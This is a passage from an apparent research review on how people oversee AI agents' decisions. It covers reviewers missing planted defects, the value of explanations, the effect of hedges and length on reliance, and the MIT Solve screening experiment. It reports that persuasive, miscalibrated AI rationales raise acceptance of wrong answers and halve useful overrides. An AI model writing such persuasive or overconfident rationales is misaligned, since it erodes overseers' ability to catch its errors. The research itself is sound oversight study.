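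| Behavioural | What people visibly did to seek or evaluate evidence beyond the agent's first output | Inspecting code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether their evaluation found and fixed the planted defect | Defect resolved or unresolved |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded than when they failed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). An operator who rechecked only work that reviewers felt unsure about would have missed most of these failures. A new interface for reviewing a web-browsing agent likewise raised people's confidence when they missed the error.

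Participants' confidence did not match the difficulty of the tasks either. They fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, where the agent had merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking. Their average confidence on the hardest task was still 4.08. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it, but their confidence hardly changed.

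Ratings of thoroughness were more useful. People rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. This is the most telling comparison because it compares each person with themselves. People also gave higher ratings when they spent longer than usual for them or ran the code more often.

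The ratings were only informative when compared with the same person's other ratings. Someone who generally gave high ratings was not detectably more thorough than someone who generally gave low ones. An operator couldn't use such ratings to rank reviewers, but a rating below a reviewer's usual level might be a reason to recheck that decision. But people gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect may make them feel they were thorough, so it's uncertain how well the ratings would work for people who don't know whether they have missed something.

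Time on task differed more clearly. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer people need to look for the defect. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish successes from failures.

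Participants' recorded actions show where their reviews failed. In only 6 of the 71 cases did they rely on the compulsory check alone. In another 23 they made a generic check, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they did not realise what the evidence meant.

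One task shows the difference between a generic check and a useful one. The agent had to add up customers' approved charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the error, but testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. An operator who counted tests and clicks would credit all three checks equally. Programming skill seemed to help: beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

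In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they noticed their own inattention only when something went wrong. One said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the main experiment, this renewed attention may have faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

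The first figure comes from twelve people and the second from only six. The difference was significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after an adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If it is real, it affects the proposal to plant known errors among an agent's decisions. Planting errors might measure how many mistakes reviewers miss but not keep reviewers alert for long, because their attention could fade after a single correct decision.

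### Putting a value on an explanation

Counting errors caught treats every error as equally costly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to measure what an explanation is worth for a particular decision. Their approach requires a list of the possible states of the world (the refund is valid or it isn't), a list of actions (approve or block), a payoff for each combination of the two, and data on how often each state occurs. The value of an explanation is then the gain in expected payoff over deciding without it:

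value of explanation = expected payoff with the explanation − expected payoff without it

An expected payoff is the average payoff over all cases, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Researchers can estimate an explanation's value by randomly giving some people the explanation and others only the case and the AI's decision. The value can be negative. Guo and colleagues call it the behavioural value because it depends on what people do with the explanation. They compare it with the possible gain for an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

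Suppose that 20 of every 100 refunds reaching a reviewer are wrong. Approving a wrong refund costs the shop £40, and blocking a valid one costs £20 in complaints and extra work. With no other information, the best policy is to approve everything, which costs 20 × £40 = £800 per hundred refunds. Blocking everything would cost 80 × £20 = £1,600.

Suppose the receipt is missing in 16 of the 20 wrong cases and in 8 of the 80 valid ones, and the agent reports in its rationale whether it found a receipt. The reviewer should then block claims without receipts and approve the rest. This lets through 4 wrong refunds, costing £160, and blocks 8 valid ones, costing another £160. The total cost falls from £800 to £320, so the rationale is worth £480 per hundred refunds, or £4.80 each. If receipts were missing equally often in wrong and valid cases, the rationale would be worth nothing, because knowing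 about the receipt would never change the best action.

That calculation assumed that the reviewer had only the rationale. Reviewers normally have the claim file too, and an ideal reader of the file would notice every missing receipt. That reader loses £320 with or without the rationale, so the rationale is worth £0. Guo and colleagues prove that the same is true of any explanation computed from the facts of the case and the AI's output, if the reader already has both. The reader could in principle work out the explanation from them, so seeing it cannot change the probability that the decision is right. In a blog post on the work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes such explanations as a "garbling" of the information in the case, meaning that they can lose some of it but never add any.

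Such an explanation can therefore help only if people do not make full use of the information they already have, which is often the case. For example, a hurried reviewer who notices only half of the missing receipts might block 8 wrong refunds and 4 valid ones, and approve the other 12 wrong ones, at a cost of (12 × £40) + (4 × £20) = £560. If the rationale draws their attention to every missing receipt, the cost drops to £320, and the explanation is worth £240 per hundred refunds even though it contains nothing new. But if the same reviewer is persuaded by a fluent rationale to approve everything, the cost rises to £800 and the explanation's value is −£240. The operator could not tell from a satisfaction score which of these had happened.

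The proof does not apply when the agent knows something that the reviewer doesn't. If the agent looked up a delivery record that the reviewer can't open, for example, a rationale that reports the record could be valuable even to an ideal reader. But the reviewer would have to trust the agent's report unless the rationale included the record. The reader also needs some relevant knowledge to judge a rationale. Guo and colleagues point out that a person with no idea how the facts relate to the outcome has no grounds for judging either the AI's answer or its explanation, and would need to be told something directly useful, such as the probability that the answer is correct.

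Hullman recommends calculating two amounts before testing an explanation on people. The first is how much more an ideal decision-maker would gain by using the facts of each case than by following one fixed policy, which is £480 in the refund example. The second is how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided, which is £240 for the hurried reviewer. If either amount is small, an experiment that finds no benefit is weak evidence about the explanation, because there was little for it to improve.

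When Guo and colleagues applied this method to the data from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgments of product reviews. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, about as much as the calculation would have predicted. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, which people did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

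The method needs cases with known answers, and someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. People may reasonably disagree about this, as when doctors treat a missed diagnosis as worse in a younger patient. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest value. An operator should also subtract the cost of the reviewer's time from the payoff. If the reviewer's time costs 50p a minute, a rationale that lets even an ideal reader reach the same verdict a minute sooner saves £50 per hundred refunds, although it adds no information.

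## Changing only the wording: hedges, tone and length

An agent can give the same reason for a refund in ten words or a hundred, formally or with a joke, and with or without an opening "I'm not sure, but". An operator can change any of these with a line in the model's instructions, so wording is probably the easiest part of a rationale to adjust. But a hedge, like the missing receipt in the earlier example, is evidence of an error only if it is more common in wrong decisions than in right ones, and the same is true of a particular length or tone.

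### The same hedge from two agents

Suppose two refund agents each make 1,000 decisions and get 200 wrong. Each opens 200 of its rationales with "I'm not sure, but".

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions with the hedge | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Right decisions with the hedge | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Chance that a hedged decision is wrong | 60% | 20% |
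| Chance that an unhedged decision is wrong | 10% | 20% |

The likelihood ratio measures how informative the hedge is:

likelihood ratio = share of wrong decisions with the hedge ÷ share of right decisions with the hedge

The ratio is 6 for agent A and 1 for agent B. Before anyone reads a rationale, the odds that a decision is wrong are 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds that a hedged decision is wrong, which are 6 to 4 for agent A and still 1 to 4 for agent B.

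Staff with time to open 200 decisions would find 120 errors by opening agent A's hedged ones. With agent B they would find 40, the same as the average for a random selection. The hedges could also mislead staff when they adjudicate. Suppose, as before, that approving a wrong refund costs £40 and blocking a valid one costs £20. Approving everything costs £8,000 with either agent. Blocking only the hedged refunds cuts the cost to £4,800 with agent A but raises it to £9,600 with agent B.

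A reviewer can't tell from a single rationale which kind of agent wrote it. To find out, the operator has to count the hedges in rationales for past decisions whose outcomes are known.

### What people do when a system sounds unsure

People do respond to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Small differences in wording also mattered: the rate was 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's".

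Some of the researchers who compared explanations with source links had earlier tested hedges alone. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could also search the web. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged (a likelihood ratio of 1).

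| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not significant. The gain in accuracy is surprising, because the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. If they had made people equally more likely to reject right and wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed the same, since the AI was right half the time.

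This is probably because the hedges prompted people to look for evidence. In the first-person group, people said they had based their answer on their own web search 34.1% of the time when the AI hedged and 23.0% when it did not. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 52.0% of the time with a hedge and 43.6% without one. When the AI was right, hedging lowered their accuracy only slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%. An uninformative hedge can therefore help if the reviewer has something to check and time to check it.

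The hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. In the first-person group, overall accuracy was about the same for hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%), and both figures were higher than in the group that saw no hedges. People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system in future.

An operator should be cautious about copying this, because the AI was wrong half the time and people with no AI did at least as well as those who saw hedges. A hedge attached at random also only reminds people to check a random set of decisions, and an operator could arrange those checks without adding hedges to the agent's rationales.

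In a follow-up, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that showing a model's uncertainty can also discourage checking. They gave 192 people similar medical questions and displayed the uncertainty as a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. A comparison group saw no uncertainty.

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. People who saw scores for each step clicked a source link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty display, and they searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

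### Hedges aimed at the errors

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) directly tested hedges with different likelihood ratios in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle, a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI can see 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern. 210 people read recorded exchanges, judged whether the AI had picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

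The AI's original messages were often vague, and some just repeated the instruction. People who saw only these messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about roughly half of the wrong moves but none of the right ones. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

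The precise descriptions probably account for part of this improvement, because someone who asked for a pink spiral can object when they read that the AI placed a blue one. On a scale of 0 to 100, people's average estimate that a move was right fell from 77.6 with the original messages to 67.3 with descriptions alone, and to 56.1 with descriptions and hedges.

The researchers used the answer key to place these hedges, which a deployed agent would not have. They therefore gave another group messages with the same hedges, placed wherever the model's own report described a close choice between several pieces. The apparent confidence of these messages was about the same as that of the messages hedged using the answer key (56.6 against 58.5 out of 100). People heeded the hedges but did not make better decisions.

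This failure occurred because the model's reported confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this ability with a statistic called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's reported confidence had an AUC of 0.5 on the moves in this study.

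Hedges based on a model's own confidence worked better where that confidence was more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people and three language models. The models answered general-knowledge and exam questions, and their internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, but their estimates had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore left out much of the information in the models' internal confidence.

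Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. Each step up in stated certainty raised readers' confidence. To simulate accurate hedging, they kept only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones significantly better than readers of the ordinary explanations did.

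However, people's own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most people knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong can show people which ones to review, even if they don't help anyone find the right answer.

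### Whether models hedge in the right places

Poelitz and colleagues also examined how GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 behaved when free to express doubt. The models almost never used a general hedge. When given the pieces as images, they asked a clarifying question on 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of instructions respectively.

GPT-5 resembled both of the invented refund agents, depending on whether it was given images or text. With images, it asked about 22.3% of the instructions that the AI in the original recordings had got wrong and 11.1% of those that AI had got right, a likelihood ratio of about 2. With text descriptions of the pieces, the figures were 29.4% and 26.5%, a ratio of about 1.1, and the difference between the two rates was not significant. The ratio an operator measures on one kind of case may therefore not hold for another.

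Adding hedges automatically would not solve the problem. If each model hedged whenever its reported uncertainty was above its own median, it would hedge on 57% to 68% of its wrong moves but also on 41% to 48% of its right ones. A hedge would therefore be between 1.2 and 1.7 times as likely on a wrong move as on a right one.

The models' uncertainty was also a better guide to some errors than to others. It rose clearly when the researchers made the instructions vaguer, but barely moved when they added look-alike pieces, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models tended to pick one of the look-alikes, with almost as much confidence as they had shown in the right piece. A refund agent with the same weakness might hedge when a customer's message is unclear, but confidently refund the wrong one of two similar orders.

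A model's choice of phrase may mean little. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely". This method allows a model to use "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it does so consistently.

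The models were only partly consistent. Different phrases had similar average confidence levels, and the level for a given phrase changed from one set of questions to another. For GPT-5, the level learned for a phrase on one set was off by an average of 0.11 (on a scale of 0 to 1) on new questions from that set, and by 0.26 on questions from a different set.

Most models ranked phrases similarly across tasks, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements. A reviewer may therefore learn more from whether an agent hedged than from whether it wrote "probably" or "likely". However, Liu and Cohan measured consistency with the model's own confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

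Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which can be overly convincing. A model may also produce text that fits the answer it has already given, much as people find extra merits in an option after choosing it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models reported 94% confidence on average regardless of how good their explanations were, which fits this account.

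### Length, tone and clarity

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For one of the models, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

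The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. An expert, or someone with the source documents at hand, might get more from the details. But an operator who asks for longer explanations can expect reviewers to become more confident whether or not the decisions are right.

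Tone has less consistent effects. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) used a language model to rewrite the same text in several tones. One neutral text described a 51-year-old defendant with only one earlier adult offence. In the humorous version, the defendant was "more into knitting than committing crimes". Participants judged each case first without any AI text, then with the neutral text, and then with the text in a randomly assigned tone.

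| Task | People | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how much they wanted to see invented films | 292 | No significant overall effect, but older people tended to raise their ratings after formal text and lower them after romantic text |
| Giving an opinion on controversial topics after reading an argument in favour | 338 | The humorous version changed agreement differently from the neutral, formal and authoritative versions |
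| Predicting a defendant's risk of reoffending | 215 | No significant overall effect on how far people changed their predictions, but a significant one on their confidence |

The third task is the closest to review, and its result is mildly reassuring, since a joke or an authoritative tone did not shift predictions much overall. But the researchers used only cases in which the AI's score matched the official dataset's, so the experiment can't show whether an authoritative tone makes people miss errors. Tone is also unlikely to help people find errors if the operator sets it once for every rationale, because it will be the same for right and wrong decisions.

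Clarity is harder to assess, because a clear rationale may make a decision both easier to check and easier to accept. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The worse one, which was not necessarily false, covered a single aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory without sources.

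People trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. In the other 216, they either trusted the worse answer more or rated the two equally. Those who preferred the worse answer often commented that it was clearer or more actionable. Specific examples also made an answer seem trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate. One participant liked an answer because it named practical resources.

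The researchers then added an explanation to each answer and asked again. The better answers might come with a list of supporting passages, while the worse ones came with a plain warning, such as that the response "has no traceable origin". People now trusted the better answer more in 165 of the 300 comparisons. In the other 135 they did not, even though the explanations were always truthful and so varied with quality as closely as a feature can. Some people said that sources didn't matter for subjective questions.

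Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The finding about clarity comes from what people wrote about their choices, not from an experiment that varied the clarity of the same answer.

### Acceptance and discrimination

The evidence is better on how these features change acceptance than on whether they improve discrimination, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity.

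| Feature | Acceptance or confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges placed at random | Agreement fell | Accuracy rose when people could search the web (Kim and colleagues) |
| Hedges aimed with the answer key, plus precise descriptions | Acceptance of wrong moves fell sharply | Improved (Poelitz and colleagues) |
| Hedges based on the model's own confidence | Confidence followed the hedge | Improved when the model's confidence was informative (Steyvers and colleagues), but not when it was close to chance (Poelitz and colleagues) |
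| Greater length | Confidence rose | No detectable improvement (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Tone | Opinions shifted, but predictions of risk did not | Not measured (Okoso and colleagues) |
| Clarity and actionability | People gave them as reasons for trust | Not tested separately (Łajewska and Balog) |

None of these experiments followed reviewers through a long series of decisions by one agent while showing them which decisions had been wrong. With that feedback, reviewers might learn to ignore agent B's hedges and act on agent A's. The experiments also didn't test using hedges to choose which decisions to open, a use that doesn't require reviewers to read differently. An operator with a few hundred audited decisions could estimate the likelihood ratio for each type of claim before showing reviewers any hedges.

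## Screening innovation proposals with and without written reasons

An operator has to decide whether to show a rationale before deciding how to word it. A large field experiment compared people who saw an AI system's verdict with people who saw the same verdict plus a written argument for it. The argument made people more likely to follow the AI's verdict, mainly when the AI recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions.

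### The competition and the three conditions

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose and receives hundreds of applications from around the world. Screeners first use a standard rubric to decide which proposals deserve a full evaluation. This resembles the selection step in selective review, because proposals that fail the screening get no further review.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues built an experiment into the first round of the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 members of the wider community. They made 3,002 decisions to pass or fail 48 real proposals, about 13 per person and 63 per proposal.

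The rubric mixed objective criteria, which a screener can settle from facts, with subjective ones, which depend on personal judgment. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, recommend passing or failing each proposal and name the criteria behind any failure. They then compared three conditions:

- No AI: screeners saw only the proposal.
- Recommendation alone: they also saw GPT-4's verdict. The researchers call this "black box" AI.
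- Recommendation with a rationale: they saw the verdict and GPT-4's written reasons for it. The researchers call this "narrative" AI.

The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions and also assigned the proposals at random. Differences between the conditions should therefore come from what the screeners saw rather than from who they were or which proposals they got.

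The rationales did not describe how GPT-4 had reached its verdicts. GPT-4 produced both through the same process of text generation, so a rationale could be plausible without being faithful. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that the team chose the word "narrative" because the AI is not really explaining itself.

### How far people followed the AI

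The team has revised its analysis since 2024, and the press covered the latest version in August and September 2026. The technology company Okoone reports the main figures from that version in its article *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Screeners reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in 54% of cases when they worked without AI, and in roughly 75% with either kind of AI help.

Most of this shift therefore came from the recommendation itself. An earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), put the effect of AI help at 19%. This probably means percentage points, since a relative increase of 19% would only raise 54% to about 64%.

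The reasons had a narrower effect, which the 2024 working paper describes in most detail. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal with either kind of AI help than without it. Adding GPT-4's reasons made no significant difference to whether people agreed with it when it recommended passing a proposal or failing one on objective criteria. But when it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had read its reasons. Experts and other screeners responded alike.

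| | 2024 working paper | 2025 conference paper | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI help | 9 points more rejections | 19% more agreement with the AI, especially on rejections | About 75% agreement, against 54% without AI |
| Added effect of reasons | 12 points more agreement with rejections on subjective criteria | More compliance | More compliance, especially with rejections |
| Quality of decisions | No headline finding | Both AI conditions beat unaided screening, and reasons added nothing | The recommendation alone beat unaided screening, but reasons removed the gain |

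The researchers link the influence of rejections to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A rejection is also easy to defend, because it commits no money and nobody will blame the screener for a venture that never started. A written case against the proposal gives the screener a ready-made justification.

### Whether the decisions were better

First-round screening has no answer key, so the researchers asked four human experts to judge the proposals. They counted a false positive when a screener passed a proposal the experts would have rejected, and a false negative when a screener failed one the experts would have advanced.

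By this standard, GPT-4's recommendation helped screeners even without written reasons. Ayoubi says that the proposals people passed with AI help tended to get higher grades from the experts, and those they failed tended to get lower ones. This counts in favour of AI assistance.

The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons improve on unaided screening. In the 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues report that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening and that reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the latest version as finding that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Okoone describes the reasons as cancelling the improvement. Under either account, an operator who already shows the recommendation gains no accuracy by adding reasons.

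With written reasons, people made fewer false positives but substantially more false negatives. A single accuracy figure can hide this change. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 proposals deserve to advance.

| | Recommendation alone | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals rejected | 10 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Poor proposals passed | 15 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Total errors | 25 | 25 |
| Cost if losing a good proposal is three times as bad | 45 | 61 |
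| Cost if passing a poor proposal is three times as bad | 55 | 39 |

In signal detection terms, the reasons in this example mostly shift the screener's criterion and leave sensitivity about the same. Whether that is harmful depends on the payoffs, as it does in Guo and colleagues' method for valuing an explanation. False negatives do the most harm in an innovation competition, because a later round can eliminate a weak proposal but can't recover a strong one that was rejected. The researchers suggest that the same caution could be welcome in fraud detection or compliance screening. But an operator who only wants more caution could ask reviewers to apply a stricter standard, without giving them written reasons.

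The more worrying result is about what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. According to Ayoubi, when GPT-4 wrongly recommended failing a good proposal, screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also saw the reasons did so 40% of the time.

Overall agreement could be similar in the two conditions despite a fall this large. If GPT-4 had wrongly rejected 5 of the 48 proposals, halving how often reviewers overrode those rejections would raise total agreement by only about 4 percentage points. An operator who monitored how often reviewers agree with an agent could miss that they were making half as many useful corrections.

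The override figures come from a spoken summary, and with only 48 proposals they may depend on a few cases. Ayoubi doesn't say how often unaided screeners passed the same proposals, so it is unclear whether the recommendation without written reasons had already led screeners to reject some good ones.

### Persuasion as a cause of overreliance

In the 2025 analysis, agreement was greater when GPT-4's rationales were more persuasive and when they were more consistent across criteria, meaning that its assessments of separate parts of the rubric all pointed the same way. Lane and colleagues conclude that people used the coherence of the text as a shortcut to a decision.

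This shortcut is reasonable when the assessments are independent. Suppose that an unfavourable assessment on one criterion is twice as likely for a poor proposal as for a good one, a likelihood ratio of 2. Three independent unfavourable assessments would have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if one overall impression determines all three, the combined ratio is still 2. GPT-4's assessments all came from the same model reading the same application, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would have been.

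Persuasion can cause overreliance even when the reader learns nothing false. The reader has a limited amount of doubt to resolve before deciding, and a coherent argument resolves it with less effort than inspecting the proposal. The latest version, as Wright quotes it, describes the narratives as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This differs from the account in which explanations reduce overreliance by making verification easier, because here the reader skips verification.

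The researchers also recorded mouse activity. In the 2024 analysis, screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when the recommendation came with written reasons. A rationale that names a fact may give a doubtful screener something to look up. But the researchers did not control how much screeners clicked, so those who clicked more may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

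A similar problem affects the analysis of persuasiveness. A proposal with obvious faults is easier to argue against convincingly, and people would reject it more often regardless of the rationale. To separate the effect of the rationale from that of the faults, researchers would have to vary how persuasive the rationale is while keeping the proposal the same.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues reported a large experiment of this kind in May 2026. People did classification tasks with known answers. Some saw only an AI prediction, and others also saw a narrative that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive.

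| Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No meaningful difference from the prediction alone, whatever the persuasiveness |
| Reliance | Narratives increased it, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong |
| Response time | More persuasive narratives may have slowed people down |
| Discrimination | More persuasive narratives may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones |

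The last two findings come from exploratory analyses, so they are weaker evidence than the first two. If they hold up, persuasive narratives failed both parts of the test for an adequate rationale, because people were no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones and worked no faster.

The narratives harmed oversight even though accuracy stayed stable, because people caught fewer of the AI's errors. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, people accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones.

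The task in Marusich and colleagues' experiment had correct answers, and the narratives still raised participants' reliance on wrong predictions. This also makes it less likely that the MIT Solve result depended on using a task without correct answers.

### Showing reasons at the right moment

A defender of rationales can reply that everyone in these experiments saw supporting arguments, including people who already trusted the AI too much. A persuasive argument might still help someone who trusts it too little. On this view, the operator should keep the rationales but choose when to show them.

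Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with people who each worked through 30 problems. Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and medical doctors chose among four possible diagnoses for invented patients. On each problem, people followed the same steps:

1. They made a decision alone.
2. They saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final decision.
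3. They learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The researchers simulated the AI, which was right 71% of the time in its main version. Without help, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%, so neither group could do well by always deferring to the AI or never deferring to it.

People's trust after one problem was strongly related to whether they accepted the AI's advice on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These rates cover only cases in which a doctor's first decision differed from the AI's.

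In the main experiments, people with low trust in the AI saw an explanation supporting its answer, and people with high trust saw a counter-explanation, which gives reasons the answer might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause also reduced overreliance but did not help people who trusted the AI too little. The benefits were similar when a real language model gave the advice.

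The results support the view that a persuasive explanation can be useful when it counters the reader's existing bias. They also suggest a reason for the failure at MIT Solve. Screeners there already tended to follow a recommendation given without reasons, and the rationale made them more likely to do so. A counter-explanation would have given them the case for a proposal that GPT-4 recommended rejecting. The MIT Solve researchers suggest testing displays that give reasons for both verdicts.

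An operator would find it hard to copy the method in full. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record, which reviewers seldom can. They also had to report their trust every time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from how people used the system, but could not reliably identify when it was high or low. The doctors' results also come from small groups of 20 people per condition.

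This design responds to the reader's trust, whether or not the AI's answer is correct, so a reader with low trust will sometimes see a supporting argument for a wrong answer. The method helps if people with low trust mostly err by rejecting good advice, which an operator would have to measure for the agent in question.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) offers a way to choose what to show without asking about trust. In the study, a language model analysed each feature of a case. Showing people all the analyses, together or one after another, did not significantly improve their decisions. An algorithm then estimated how each analysis would affect a person's decision and selected which ones to display. With this selection, people were more accurate and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. The result fits the timing argument, though it concerns analyses of a case's features and not a rationale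 for the AI's verdict.

### From judging proposals to checking decisions

A reviewer can often establish whether an agent's decision was correct, but the promise of a health venture is a matter of opinion. The errors at MIT Solve were disagreements with a panel of four, and another panel might have judged some of the proposals differently. A screener who passed a proposal against the panel's judgment may have seen something the panel missed.

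In the 2024 analysis, written reasons increased agreement with rejections on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. The reasons seem to have been most persuasive where screeners could not settle the matter by looking up a fact. This is evidence against applying the 12-point effect to decisions about dates, payments or missing documents.

Explanations can help people find errors, given the right kind of question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with different kinds of AI help. Recovery is the share of questions the AI got wrong that people still answered correctly.

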